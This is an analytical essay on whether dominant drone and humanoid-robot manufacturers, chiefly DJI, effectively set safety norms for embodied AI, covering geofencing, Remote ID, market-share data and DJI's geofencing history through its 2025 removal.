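# Drone and robot manufacturers and the setting of safety rules for embodied AI

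## The question and the terms it needs

In January 2025 DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the drones flown in the United States, released a software update that ended automatic flight blocking over American airports. Before the update, a DJI drone would not start its motors inside a closed zone on the company's map unless DJI had issued an unlocking licence. According to DJI (2025), the pilot's app now shows a warning there, and the pilot decides whether to fly. American regulators had never required the blocking, so DJI could remove it without permission.

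Drones and robots that move among people need rules about how high and how fast they may go, how much force they may use, and where they may not go. Legislatures, aviation authorities and standards committees write some of those rules. Manufacturers write others into software that prevents the machine from doing certain things. A few companies, most of them Chinese, build most consumer drones and a large share of legged and humanoid robots. Does a company in that position get to decide what that kind of machine may do?

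### Machines and their limits

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a drone or robot. One example is a warehouse robot that finds its own way round a pallet left in the aisle. A chatbot is not embodied AI because it has no body, and neither is a welding arm that repeats one programmed path. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place the category at the intersection of these two kinds of technology, and concede that the name is partly marketing, meant to set recent products apart from older robotics.

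The boundary of embodied AI is loose, and consumer drones sit close to it. A hobbyist steers a quadcopter by hand, and its software does little more than avoid obstacles or follow its owner. Drones still matter to the question because they were mass-marketed, restricted by software and regulated by governments years before walking robots were. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes general-purpose embodied AI as still mostly at the research, pilot or early-commercial stage.

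Firmware is software that is stored in a device and controls its hardware. The maker can usually update it, as when a home router restarts at night with a new security setting. The *firmware* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists definitions that disagree on whether the code can change while it runs. For drones and robots, it matters more who can change the code. Normally the manufacturer can, over the internet, long after the customer has taken the machine home. Part of the control software may also be in a phone app, as DJI's zone warnings are, and it matters who can change that too.

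A safety limit is a restriction in a machine's hardware or software, such as a maximum height, speed or force. For example, an electric scooter may stop accelerating at 25 kilometres an hour. Some limits are fixed, while users can adjust others. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) requires that drones in the lightest class, under 250 grams, be unable to climb more than 120 metres above their take-off point. In the next class up, the maker may instead fit a height limit that the pilot sets.

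Geofencing is software that stops a drone from entering or taking off in a mapped area. Hire scooters that cut out at the gate of a park work the same way. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) describes how the drone repeatedly compares its satellite navigation position with a database of closed areas. For a circular zone of radius *r*, the drone is inside when its distance *d* from the centre is less than *r*. For a zone with an irregular outline, the software projects a line from the drone's position and counts the edges it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside.

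The software's developers decide separately what happens when a drone's position matches a restricted area in the database. The software might send the pilot a message, force a landing or keep the motors from starting. Errors in the database's boundaries can keep people out of places where they may lawfully fly or let them into places where they may not.

Geo-awareness makes the same comparison but only warns the pilot, without restricting the flight. EU law defines the function as using data that member states provide. The French maker Parrot (2023) manages its own data on restricted areas, switches the function on by default and lets the pilot turn it off. Makers' maps can differ from official ones, so the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, told pilots in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS) Geo-Awareness* (2023) not to rely on the built-in version alone.

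Remote ID is a signal that a drone broadcasts in flight, giving its identity and position and its operator's location. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compares it to a licence plate, and GAO, the congressional watchdog, repeats the comparison in *Drones* (2024). The comparison is a good one because a plate lets the police find the driver but does not slow the car. According to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*, the owner of an older drone can comply with the Remote ID rule by attaching a module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the operator's current position.

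### Where a safety norm comes from

A safety norm is any shared expectation of what a safe machine does. It can come from a maker's default, industry custom, a formal standard or a law. The same limit may pass through several of these, so it helps to distinguish them.

A maker's default is the setting a machine has when it leaves the factory. It applies only to that maker's products and needs nobody else's consent. Liu compares the instruments that already govern embodied AI and sorts them into binding legislation, technical standards, management-system standards and voluntary frameworks, all of which are texts that an institution has adopted. A default can shape behaviour without any such text, and an outsider may learn of it only when the machine fails to do something.

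Custom begins when rival makers do the same thing, though no one requires it, because buyers, insurers or engineers have come to expect it. Leswing (2015), writing in *Fortune* about drones near airports, thought the industry wanted to handle the problem itself, in effect predicting that custom would take the place of law.

A formal standard is a technical document agreed in a recognised standards body, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Aerospace series* (2026), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), includes a part on geo-awareness that sets minimum performance for the pilot's alerts and covers geofencing as an optional extra. Makers don't have to follow it, but a voluntary standard can be hard to avoid in practice. When the EU cites a standard of this kind in its Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the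 corresponding law, and a maker who doesn't follow it has to prove compliance another way.

Laws are backed by penalties, and different laws can bind different people. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) requires pilots on ordinary flights that need no prior authorisation to keep the drone within 120 metres of the closest point of the earth's surface. A separate rule requires manufacturers to limit the lightest class of drone to 120 metres above the take-off point. Suppose a pilot launches one of these drones from the top of a 150-metre cliff, climbs 50 metres and flies well out over the beach. The drone is now 200 metres above the ground, so the pilot is breaking the law even though the drone is within its built-in limit.

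### What would count as de facto control

De facto control is the power to decide in practice what machines do, without legal authority to make rules. Before 2025, DJI had what looks very much like this power. A pilot could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport but, as DJI acknowledges, still have to apply to the company and wait for a manual review before the drone would unlock.

A company that appears to set the safety rules may only be doing what it expects a regulator to demand. Evidence for de facto control therefore has to cover three points.

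The maker could have chosen otherwise. Good evidence of this is a competitor selling a similar machine with a different setting, or the maker later reversing its choice without legal consequences. The claim fails if a physical limit determined the setting. If a small battery keeps a drone within two kilometres of its pilot, for example, nobody chose that range for safety.

A manufacturer sets a norm only if others adopt its limit, whether they are rivals, standards committees, regulators or large customers who write it into their purchasing terms. Otherwise, it controls only its own machines. Matching limits prove little alone, since two manufacturers may both have read the same draft law, so the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time also matter. The distinction between setting a norm and controlling one's own machines is less clear when one company makes most of the machines,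 because its default then reaches most users even if every rival ignores it.

A maker's choice to adopt a safety limit is voluntary only if no authority compelled it, including the government of the country where the maker is based and those of the countries where it sells. Threats make this harder to judge. If a regulator signals that it will impose a rule unless industry acts, a maker who then acts "voluntarily" has chosen the form of the limit and perhaps its timing, but had little choice about whether to have one.

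### The dominance argument

The worry that software makers govern without being appointed is older than consumer drones. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig put it in general form around the time of his 1999 book *Code, and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. His essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* called code a regulator in its own right and warned that when government steps aside, "other interests take their place." *Regulation by Software* (2005), a law-review note that builds on Lessig's work, adds that software, unlike a legal rule, cannot be ignored. A driver can break a speed limit and risk the fine, but has to tamper with the engine to beat a speed governor.

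Applied to drones and robots, the thought becomes an argument in five premises:

1. A few makers supply most of the machines and the key parts inside them.
2. Where the law is silent, the maker's firmware determines what the machine will not do.
3. That choice holds after sale.
4. Regulators and standards bodies adopt it.
5. What holds for drones holds for robots run by AI.

The conclusion is that whoever dominates manufacturing sets the safety norms for embodied AI.

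The premise about supply includes parts because a market with many brands may still depend on one or two suppliers of motors, sensors or control boards. If limits are built into those components, counting brands will understate how concentrated decisions about them are.

"Where the law is silent" includes cases where a country has strict rules on where pilots can fly but none requiring the aircraft itself to stay out of restricted areas. American policy on drones near airports is an example. According to DJI, the FAA has advanced the principle that the operator is responsible, and regulators have chosen Remote ID, automated flight approvals and training over mandatory geofencing.

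The premise about what happens after sale can fail in two different ways. Owners or third parties may remove a limit, in which case the maker's choice did not hold. Or the maker may withdraw the limit, which if anything demonstrates its control over the machine. Anyone who confuses the two will read the January 2025 update as evidence for whichever side they already favoured.

A dominant manufacturer's control over its machines becomes a norm when regulators adopt its rules. If this premise fails and the others hold, the manufacturer still decides what its machines do, but only until a legislature intervenes. Supporting the premise requires evidence that regulators copied the manufacturer's rules. A regulator that sets the same height limit because of the altitudes at which crewed aircraft fly has not copied the manufacturer's firmware limit.

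The step from drones to robots matters most for the future, and it rests on an analogy. A drone's height limit is an explicit rule. The software compares altitude with a number and stops the climb. Newer robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which, as Perlo and colleagues explain, treat control as next-token prediction. The model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces the next movement much as a chatbot produces the next word. No single line in such a model corresponds to "do not push a person", so what the robot will do depends heavily on whoever trained the model, which may not be the company that built the robot's body. Liu argues that control can accumulate upstream with cloud, model or platform providers while the effects on safety and jobs appear where the machines work. Stopping safely is also harder for some robots, because a drone can simply keep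 its motors off before take-off, while a humanoid that loses power in mid-stride falls over.

### The rival view

On the rival view, governments and standards bodies set the norms and makers comply. Its defenders can cite the same drones. EU law defines geo-awareness and remote identification, sets the 120-metre figure, and bans the sale of any drone that does not meet the requirements for its class. Public authorities establish the geographical zones. Once a drone is on the market, its maker may update the software only if the update does not affect the product's compliance. This counts against the premise that the maker's choice holds after sale. National authorities can order a withdrawal or recall, even for a drone that meets every listed requirement if they find that it still presents a risk.

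The order of events in Europe also seems to fit this view. The regulation came in 2019. In 2024 the European Commission adopted a decision on a harmonised standard for direct remote identification that had been drafted to support the regulation. CEN's geo-awareness standard, which the Commission had requested, followed in 2026 as a way of showing compliance with the regulation.

A defender of the rival view would call a maker's voluntary limit a stopgap. DJI gives a similar account of its own limits. It says it introduced geofencing in 2013, when formal rules were sparse, and now displays the FAA's data in place of its own. That account deserves some skepticism. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* pointed out that the company faced a possible American ban within the year, which gave it a strong reason to present itself as following regulators.

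Those who argue for dominance can reply that the European chronology may start too late. DJI says it was the first to put altitude limits, GPS-based geofencing and Remote ID into drones. If regulators got the idea from products already on sale, then the manufacturer acted before the sequence from law to standard to product began.

The two views differ most clearly when a maker and an authority want different things. If the dominance argument is right, a limit that the authorities seem to value will disappear from most machines and stay gone once a dominant maker drops it. If the rival view is right, a rule will soon replace the limit, or else the authorities never valued it much. Each view could hold in some cases and not in others. The EU has product rules for drones, a large market and the power to order recalls, so it may well set the norm for drones, while the maker's default could be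 the only limit on a humanoid robot in somebody's kitchen.

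## How concentrated drone and robot manufacturing is

The dominance argument starts from the claim that a few makers build most of the machines and the key parts inside them. Whether that is true depends on which share one counts. A maker's share of sales is its portion of the machines sold in a given period. Its share of the installed base is its portion of the machines in use. A supplier's share of a critical part, such as motors or laser sensors, is its portion of all units of that part across all brands of machine.

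Each of these shares gives a company a different kind of power. A large share of sales lets a maker choose the settings that most new owners start with. A large share of the installed base lets it change, through an update, what machines bought years ago will do. DJI's January 2025 update, for example, reached drones that Americans already owned. Control of a part lets a supplier withhold it from a rival, or impose the same limit on every brand that uses it.

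A manufacturer's share of drone sales can quickly diverge from its share of drones in use. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and their components to its Covered List, which bars equipment from new authorisation. New DJI models can no longer enter the American market, but as the Chinese business school CKGSB explains, owners may keep flying the drones they have and shops may sell their stocks of models approved earlier. DJI could therefore lose most of its American sales and still have made most of the drones in use there. How long that lasts depends on how quickly people stop using their drones, and many seem to stop soon. ASSURE, an alliance of universities that researches drones for the FAA, summarised the first year of one study in its *sUAS Traffic Analysis*. It found high rates of abandonment, especially after the first three or four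 months of use.

### Drones in American airspace

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), the final report of the same study (project A50), provides direct evidence of who made the drones in use. Remote ID signals travel by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a receiver on the ground can log any drone that broadcasts nearby. The researchers' partner, Pierce Aerospace, set up two receivers in Indianapolis, two in neighbouring Fishers, one each in Columbus and Terre Haute, Indiana, and one in Daytona Beach, Florida. The seven receivers ran from November 2023 to November 2024. The researchers then looked up each drone's serial number in the FAA's database of makers' compliance declarations to find its maker and model.

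The researchers logged 2,524 drones with a serial number. DJI made 2,178 of them (86.3%) and nine other companies made 14. They could not identify the manufacturer of the other 332.

The 86.3% figure treats every unidentified drone as if another company had made it. Excluding the 332 unidentified drones from the 2,524 logged leaves 2,192 of known make, of which DJI made 2,178, or 99.4%. If DJI had made all 332 unidentified drones, its share of the whole sample would also be 99.4%, so its true share of the drones logged is between 86.3% and 99.4%. The researchers think most of the unidentified signals came from add-on modules that owners fit to older drones. A module's number can be traced to its owner but doesn't show the type of drone, so an old DJI Phantom and a home-built racer fitted with modules would both be counted as unidentified.

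The researchers warn against generalising from their sample to the whole country. They had few receivers and trouble getting access to airports, so they put the receivers where they could, which makes this a convenience sample. Four of the five places are in one state. Reception was short-ranged, with two-thirds of all messages coming from within a mile of a receiver. The researchers also suspect that the sample overstates DJI's share, because DJI built Remote ID into its drones early and a drone that doesn't broadcast isn't counted.

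According to the report, DJI's share of active drones fell from a peak of 93.9% in January 2024 to 85.6% by the end of the year, which it suggests may be a sign of rivals reducing the company's lead. But the unidentified share rose from under 10% to almost 15% over the sampling period, which the researchers attribute mainly to owners fitting modules to older drones. That could account for much of DJI's apparent decline without any rival selling more.

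ASSURE's follow-up project, A83, found a higher share for DJI. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* quotes ASSURE's 2025 annual report as saying that DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected, the American maker Skydio slightly more than 1%, and everyone else less than 2.4%. These are shares of drones, not of flights as the article's title suggests. The project's page, *Analyze Drone Traffic*, dates the work from November 2024 to December 2025, calls the findings preliminary and mentions problems with data quality.

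The three A83 figures add up to about 100%, which leaves no room for an unidentified class. DJI's 96% should therefore be compared with the A50 figure of 99.4%, not with 86.3%, which would suggest a ten-point gain. On that comparison, DJI's share fell by about three points, while Skydio's rose from one drone in 2,192 to about one in a hundred. Even this is weak evidence of a trend, because the receivers were probably in different places and makers and owners had spent another year adding Remote ID.

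The scale of A83 is uncertain as well. DroneXL, a drone news site, reports that the data run to November 2025 and come from 166 sensors at 64 locations, the same network that A50 used. A50's final report used seven. The numbers 166 and 64 appear in ASSURE's summary of A50's first year, when the researchers' equipment detected only DJI drones. That equipment could not have detected Skydio drones, so the figure of 64 sites may have been carried over from the older project.

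By contrast, Dedrone, a seller of drone-detection systems, found that DJI's share of its detections fell from 95% in 2024 to 83% in the same period of 2025, as home-built and radio-silent drones, which Remote ID receivers miss, became more common. Dedrone profits when customers believe that the threat is becoming more varied. Its figures also count detections rather than individual drones, so a drone that flies every day can count more than one that flies once.

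### The worldwide estimate

The usual industry estimate is that DJI has 70 to 80% of the global drone market. CKGSB cites unnamed "industry estimates" of over 70% of the consumer market, but elsewhere in the same article gives DJI almost three-quarters of all drones sold, which is a different quantity. ASSURE's first-year summary gives about 76% by sales volume, and DroneXL gives 76 to 90%. None of the three names a survey, so they shouldn't be counted as separate measurements. The estimate may be roughly right, but DJI is privately held and publishes little about its finances, so outsiders can't check it against the company's accounts.

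The biggest gap in the detection data is the drones that broadcast nothing, but even a rough estimate helps. By April 2025, according to A50's final report, about half of commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, or roughly 40% of the two together. If each registration is one drone and DJI made 86.3% of those that broadcast, DJI made less than half of all registered drones only if it made fewer than about 26% of the rest. That would be surprising if DJI sells anywhere near 70% of consumer drones, particularly since the drones that don't broadcast are presumably older on average and DJI was already well established when people bought them.

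So the supply premise holds for drones in the United States, with the exact share uncertain and the leader not in doubt.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are a far younger market, and the available figures are estimates of shipments. TechNode (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, including 5,168 from AgiBot of Shanghai, 4,200 from Unitree of Hangzhou and 1,000 from UBTech of Shenzhen. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reports that another firm, IDC, counted around 18,000, including about 5,200 from AgiBot. AgiBot's share is 39% by Omdia's count and 29% by IDC's.

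It is also unclear which company shipped the most humanoids in 2025. Unitree announced that it had shipped more than 5,500, which would put it ahead of AgiBot, while Fortune (2026), also citing Omdia, reports that both shipped more than 5,000. American makers were far behind on every count. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* lists Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla among the companies that shipped between 150 and 500 units each. The six largest makers in Omdia's ranking were all based in China, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

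Counts for the first half of 2026 differ more. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's figures, and *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (The Standard, 2026) reports those of Counterpoint Research. The total in *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (TechNode, 2026) matches the count by a third firm, Smart Analytics Global.

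| Count, first half of 2026 | Shipped worldwide | AgiBot | Unitree | All Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, in Koetsier | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 (35%) | roughly 5,000 (20%) | 95% |
| Counterpoint, in The Standard | over 22,000 | about 9,700 (43%) | over 7,000 (31%) | at least 86% (top five alone) |
| Smart Analytics Global, in TechNode | about 19,100 | about 8,400 (44%) | 5,900 (31%) | over 97% |

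According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), a Chinese industry alliance claims a higher number than any of these, saying that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000 humanoid robots in the same six months. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) cautions that many such estimates rely on company reports. The firms may also define "humanoid" differently. AgiBot's range includes full-size walking robots, half-size ones and a model on wheels.

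AgiBot leads in all three counts, and it and Unitree together account for between 55% and 75% of shipments. According to Counterpoint figures reported by Modern Robotics & A.I., companies shipped more than 16,000 robots in the third quarter. AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech shipped about 75% of them, down from about 78% in the first half of the year.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration, puts drones and humanoids on one scale. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market equally concentrated. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, gives Counterpoint's figures for humanoid makers' market shares in the first half of 2026: AgiBot 43%, Unitree 31%, Galbot about 5%, UBTech 4.4% and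 Leju 2.9%. The squares of these shares add up to about 2,860, and the many small makers who share the rest add little, so the market is about as concentrated as one with three and a half equal companies.

DJI's 86.3% share of the A50 sample alone adds about 7,450 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is equivalent to a market of 1.3 equal-sized companies. A 99.4% share is equivalent to about one. The comparison is rough because it sets an American fleet against worldwide shipments. But even if DJI had only 70% of world sales, the drone market would be equivalent to about two equal-sized companies at most.

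Far fewer humanoids than drones are in use. IDC's count of 18,000 humanoids for 2025 and Counterpoint's count of about 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 56,000 worldwide, whereas Americans alone had registered about 825,000 drones for commercial and recreational use by November 2025. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, which would be about 36% of the 56,000. This estimate mixes two firms' methods, leaves out the few robots sold before 2025 and assumes that everything AgiBot built has shipped and still works.

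A lead in humanoid robots may not last, because so few are in use. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that IDC expects shipments to pass 750,000 units by 2030. Even if the true figure is half that, the robots now in use will soon be a small fraction of the total, and the company that sells the most in 2029 will have more influence over what humanoids do than the 2026 leader. DJI, by contrast, released its first complete drone in 2013 and has had more than a decade to build up its fleet.

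These counts exclude four-legged robots, which AgiBot also makes. A company's share of humanoids does not indicate its share of four-legged robots.

### A dominant country without a dominant company

Chinese makers together have a share of humanoids comparable to DJI's share of American drones, but no single Chinese maker comes close to that share. *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence* (Yang and Guo, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry released figures in January 2026 showing more than 140 humanoid makers and over 330 models. By July the ministry counted more than 400 models, over half the world total, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Makers elsewhere therefore have less than half of the world's models and about a twentieth of its shipments.

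A national share of 95% does not give any single manufacturer the power to set limits. If AgiBot capped its robots' walking speed at a level that shop owners found too slow, they could buy from Unitree or Galbot, and AgiBot would have a commercial reason to raise the cap. Drone pilots who disliked DJI's airport blocking had much less choice. With more than a hundred competitors, a strict default is hard for one company to keep unless the others adopt it too, and a lax one may spread because no company wants to sell the slowest robots. The two leaders could probably establish a common practice if they agreed on one, since together they ship more than half of all humanoids.

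China's share can work like DJI's only if something makes the companies act alike, such as a government order, a common standard or a supplier they all depend on. The industry ministry set up a technical committee for humanoid standards in December 2025, with Unitree's founder and an AgiBot co-founder among its vice-chairs, and companies could coordinate through it. But the ministry would have had a hand in any limits set that way, which fits the rival view that governments set the norms at least as well as it fits the dominance argument. The distinction matters for the dominance argument because it credits the power to manufacturers, although it might matter little to a buyer in Germany or Brazil, since the decision would be made in China either way.

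Customers in China bought about 78% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, Koetsier reports, so China's regulators have authority over most of the users as well as most of the makers. Gasgoo reports that AgiBot took over 45% of the Chinese market. Its worldwide total of about 8,600 robots equals about 45% of the roughly 19,000 sold in China, so nearly all of them must have stayed there, although the company has also put 100 into ASDA supermarkets as shopping guides. DJI is much more exposed to foreign governments, because the United States makes up around 34% of the world drone market, according to CKGSB.

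### Parts inside the machines

In the drone industry, the same companies largely control both the parts and the finished machines. CKGSB describes DJI as building its drones mostly from its own components, including motors, batteries and power-management systems, though it buys some of its camera sensors. The company began by selling components to hobbyists who built their own drones. Because DJI makes both the parts and the software that runs them, no outside supplier of motors or batteries is in an obvious position to override the limits it sets on its drones.

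Concentration is harder to judge for humanoids because shipment counts show the brand of the finished robot, not who made its motors, batteries or sensors. A maker with 5% of shipments could supply joints to half its rivals without these figures showing it. Until someone counts the parts, there is much less evidence for the premise's claim about humanoid parts than for its claim about whole humanoids.

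A supplier's control over robots depends as much on the kind of part it makes as on its market share. Electric motors in robots commonly use rare-earth magnets, and China makes most of these, so it can slow foreign competitors' production by holding back exports. Control of magnets affects which companies stay in business, and so whose defaults people live with. But it gives the magnet maker no say in those defaults, because a magnet contains no software and cannot cap a robot's speed. A reducer, the gearbox that trades a motor's speed for force, physically limits what a joint can do. A battery or a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may contain its own firmware, which could give its supplier a means of control that a magnet maker lacks.

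Safety-certified scanners and controllers need a separate count. A safety scanner watches the floor around a machine and signals when someone comes too close, and a safety controller responds by slowing or stopping the machine. Both must be designed so that a fault inside them also leads to a safe state, which ordinary navigation lidar doesn't guarantee. The German companies SICK and Pilz sell both devices to factories, so the firms that help decide when an industrial machine stops are not necessarily the ones that lead in humanoids. Their influence on humanoids depends on whether humanoid makers fit such devices. By IDC's count, about 69% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, and those buyers probably have less reason than a car plant to insist on safety-certified devices.

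## DJI's geofencing from 2013 to its removal in 2025

The second premise of the dominance argument is that DJI's settings decide something the law leaves open. If that is false, DJI's share of the drones in use doesn't matter to the argument. DJI's geofence is the best evidence for the premise, because American law never required one and DJI kept it in force in the United States from 2013 until January 2025.

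### How the block worked

Before take-off and throughout the flight, a DJI drone's software compared its satellite position with a stored map of zones. *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, by Hunterbrook, a news outlet with an affiliated investment fund, quotes DJI's description of how the drone responded. The drone would not take off inside a restricted zone. If it reached the edge of a zone in flight, it slowed down and hovered there. If it still got inside, it began to land, and the pilot could steer it sideways but not control its height.

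Most zones did much less than that. *On the Lookout* (Werfelman, 2018), a Flight Safety Foundation article, describes three levels. In a warning zone, the pilot saw a message and could carry on, which is geo-awareness rather than geofencing. In an authorization zone, the drone refused to fly until the pilot overrode the restriction. In a restricted zone, the pilot needed an unlock code from DJI.

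To override an authorization zone, a pilot needed a verified DJI account. According to *DJI brings geofencing to drones*, a 2015 news report, verification required a credit card, debit card or mobile phone number. DJI did not charge for this and collected these details so that investigators could trace the pilot if the flight caused trouble. Unlocking a restricted zone took longer because the pilot had to send DJI proof of FAA permission and wait for staff to review it. DJI allowed no unlocking in a few places, such as Washington, according to sUAS News' *DJI Launches Public Beta of New Geofencing System* (2016).

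The block failed if the drone had no position or an outdated map. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, conceded the first problem to The Verge's Hollister in *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying* (2025). A pilot could disable the GPS or wrap it in tin foil, leaving the software with no position to compare with the map. The map went out of date whenever an authority closed airspace at short notice, such as over a wildfire or a stadium, and the drone received these temporary closures only if the pilot connected it to the internet before flying.

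### A pilot with permission

Suppose a roofer wants to photograph a damaged roof beside a runway. The job is ordinary, since Welsh estimates that about half of American urban areas lie inside controlled airspace, where drone pilots need FAA permission. The roofer sends a request through LAANC, the FAA's automated approval system, which checks it against airspace data and a grid map that sets a maximum drone height for each square around the airport. LAANC approves more than 90% of requests automatically, ASSURE reports. The roofer's approval runs from ten o'clock to eleven.

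The roof is inside one of DJI's restricted zones, so the drone will not take off. The roofer sends DJI the FAA approval and waits for a code. Welsh told Hollister that a person had to review every application and that DJI tried to finish within an hour. DroneDJ (2018) had reported a target of 30 minutes. If the approval ends at 11:00 and the code arrives at 10:55, the roofer has five minutes left to fly. ASSURE found that 45% of approvals at the airport in Columbus, Indiana, lasted an hour or less.

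The FAA had expressly allowed this flight, but the drone still stayed on the ground. DJI's power therefore went beyond the premise, which covers only cases where the law is silent. If a pilot owned only DJI drones, the company could block flights the government had approved.

The block covered only a small area. Farther from the runway, the roofer could have unlocked the drone with a phone number, and farther still the app would only have displayed a message.

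### Who drew the zones

DJI voluntarily introduced its first no-fly zones around airports in 2013, enforcing them through its drones' software. The zones were circles, and later ones reached five miles from the airport's centre. In Bloomberg Government's *Gatwick-Style Drone Chaos Could Happen Here, Absent FAA Clarity*, DJI spokesman Adam Lisberg said that the five-mile limit was "just sort of slapped in there" at a time when the FAA was acting out of an abundance of caution. He also said that DJI's software could only handle circles in those years.

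On Monday 26 January 2015 a DJI Phantom crashed in the White House grounds. Kedmey (2015) reported that by Wednesday the company had promised an update that would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and geofence more than 10,000 airports. DJI called the update mandatory. It would add the company's own enforcement to an existing ban on drone flights over the capital.

In November 2015 DJI announced the next version, Geospatial Environment Online (GEO), and opened a public test of it in North America and Europe on 31 December. The start-up AirMap supplied live data on temporary closures. DJI also added prisons and power plants, which raise security concerns that have little to do with aviation. The announcement, DJI (2015), describes GEO as covering places where flight may break a regulation or may simply "raise safety concerns." In the latter cases DJI relied on its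 own judgment, or its data supplier's, about where drones should not fly.

DJI was under pressure in 2015, which weakens any claim that GEO was purely voluntary. In August, the Department of Homeland Security issued an alert after drones flew close to airliners at Kennedy Airport on three consecutive days. Senator Chuck Schumer then introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but it stalled. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer quoted by Leswing, saw the industry's move partly as a way to persuade government to hold off on "draconian legislation." A rival American maker, 3D Robotics, introduced geofencing in the same week as DJI, and a smaller one, Hexo, endorsed the idea without having fully built it. The timing suggests that DJI and 3D Robotics were responding to the same threat rather than one copying the other.

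In October 2018 DJI redrew its American airport zones after the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, and the American Association of Airport Executives reviewed the old map. AOPA found that the map restricted some areas without improving safety and protected others too little. It suggested that DJI follow Part 77, the FAA's set of imaginary surfaces around each runway that obstacles should not pierce. DJI replaced its circular zones with a three-dimensional "bow tie" along the runway and its approaches. According to AIN's *DJI Improves Drone Geofencing* (2018), the design followed the principles of a section of that year's FAA Reauthorization Act on the final approach to runways at major airports.

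According to Newsshooter, the strictest zone became a rectangle 1.2 kilometres wide around each runway and the flight paths at its ends, and a milder restriction covered an oval reaching 6 kilometres from the runway. For an airport with a single three-kilometre runway, the area inside the outer boundary fell from about 200 square kilometres, when it was a circle, to about 150. The change gave drone pilots more room to fly beside the runway while better protecting aircraft on approach.

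In 2019 DJI extended the new shapes to 32 European countries, 19 of which had no advanced geofencing from the company before then. The British firm Altitude Angel replaced AirMap as DJI's airspace-data supplier in Europe, and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, supplied data on temporary closures.

Over six years, public bodies and pilots' groups supplied more and more of the boundaries on DJI's map. DJI still decided whether a boundary should stop a drone, how strictly to enforce it, and who could get past it. It also chose the companies that supplied the data, and changed them when it liked. In 2018, most of the airport boundaries on the map matched regulators' own, but regulators had no say in what happened when a drone reached one.

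### Why DJI stopped blocking

DJI first replaced the block with a warning in Europe, starting in January 2024 with Britain, Belgium, Germany, France and some other countries. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. The change took effect in the United States on 13 January 2025. According to DJI, drones kept the old zones until their owners connected the app to the internet and clicked "Update".

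The company gave several reasons, of varying strength. The main one was that aviation law makes the operator responsible. Welsh compared a drone to a Cessna, which does not stop its pilot from entering closed airspace. But a Cessna pilot has had flight training and holds a licence, which weakens the comparison. Welsh himself said in the same interview that DJI introduced geofencing because anyone could buy one of its drones in a shop and be flying it within half an hour. American hobbyists must now take a safety test, which has narrowed the gap in knowledge since 2013 but not closed it.

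DJI's complaint about delay is stronger. Geofencing blocked police and fire crews when they travelled to help a neighbouring agency. Wayne Baker, who runs DJI's work with public safety agencies, said some ran into the blocks daily or weekly. DJI had set up a scheme for such agencies, but it stopped working when a pilot moved to a new area or changed logins. When asked whether a delay had ever led to a death, Baker said DJI had no evidence that one had. Delay by itself justifies only faster unlocking or exemptions for rescuers, not letting every hobbyist fly over a nuclear plant. DJI considered keeping blocks around a few of the most sensitive sites but decided against it, arguing that this would still take responsibility away from the operator.

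DJI also said that its old zones, which followed the International Civil Aviation Organization's Annex 14 standard, did not always match the FAA's maps. Switching to FAA data solved that, but DJI could just as easily have used the data to block flights as to warn pilots.

The company also stood to save money. It had been processing applications around the clock, and Welsh said the burden had been growing exponentially, but that cost had never been much of a focus. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, noted that the announcement came ten days after the Department of Commerce took a step towards banning DJI drones, which led some people to read it as retaliation. DJI flatly denied this and said it had planned the change months earlier. The first removals in Europe came a full year before the announcement, which supports DJI's account.

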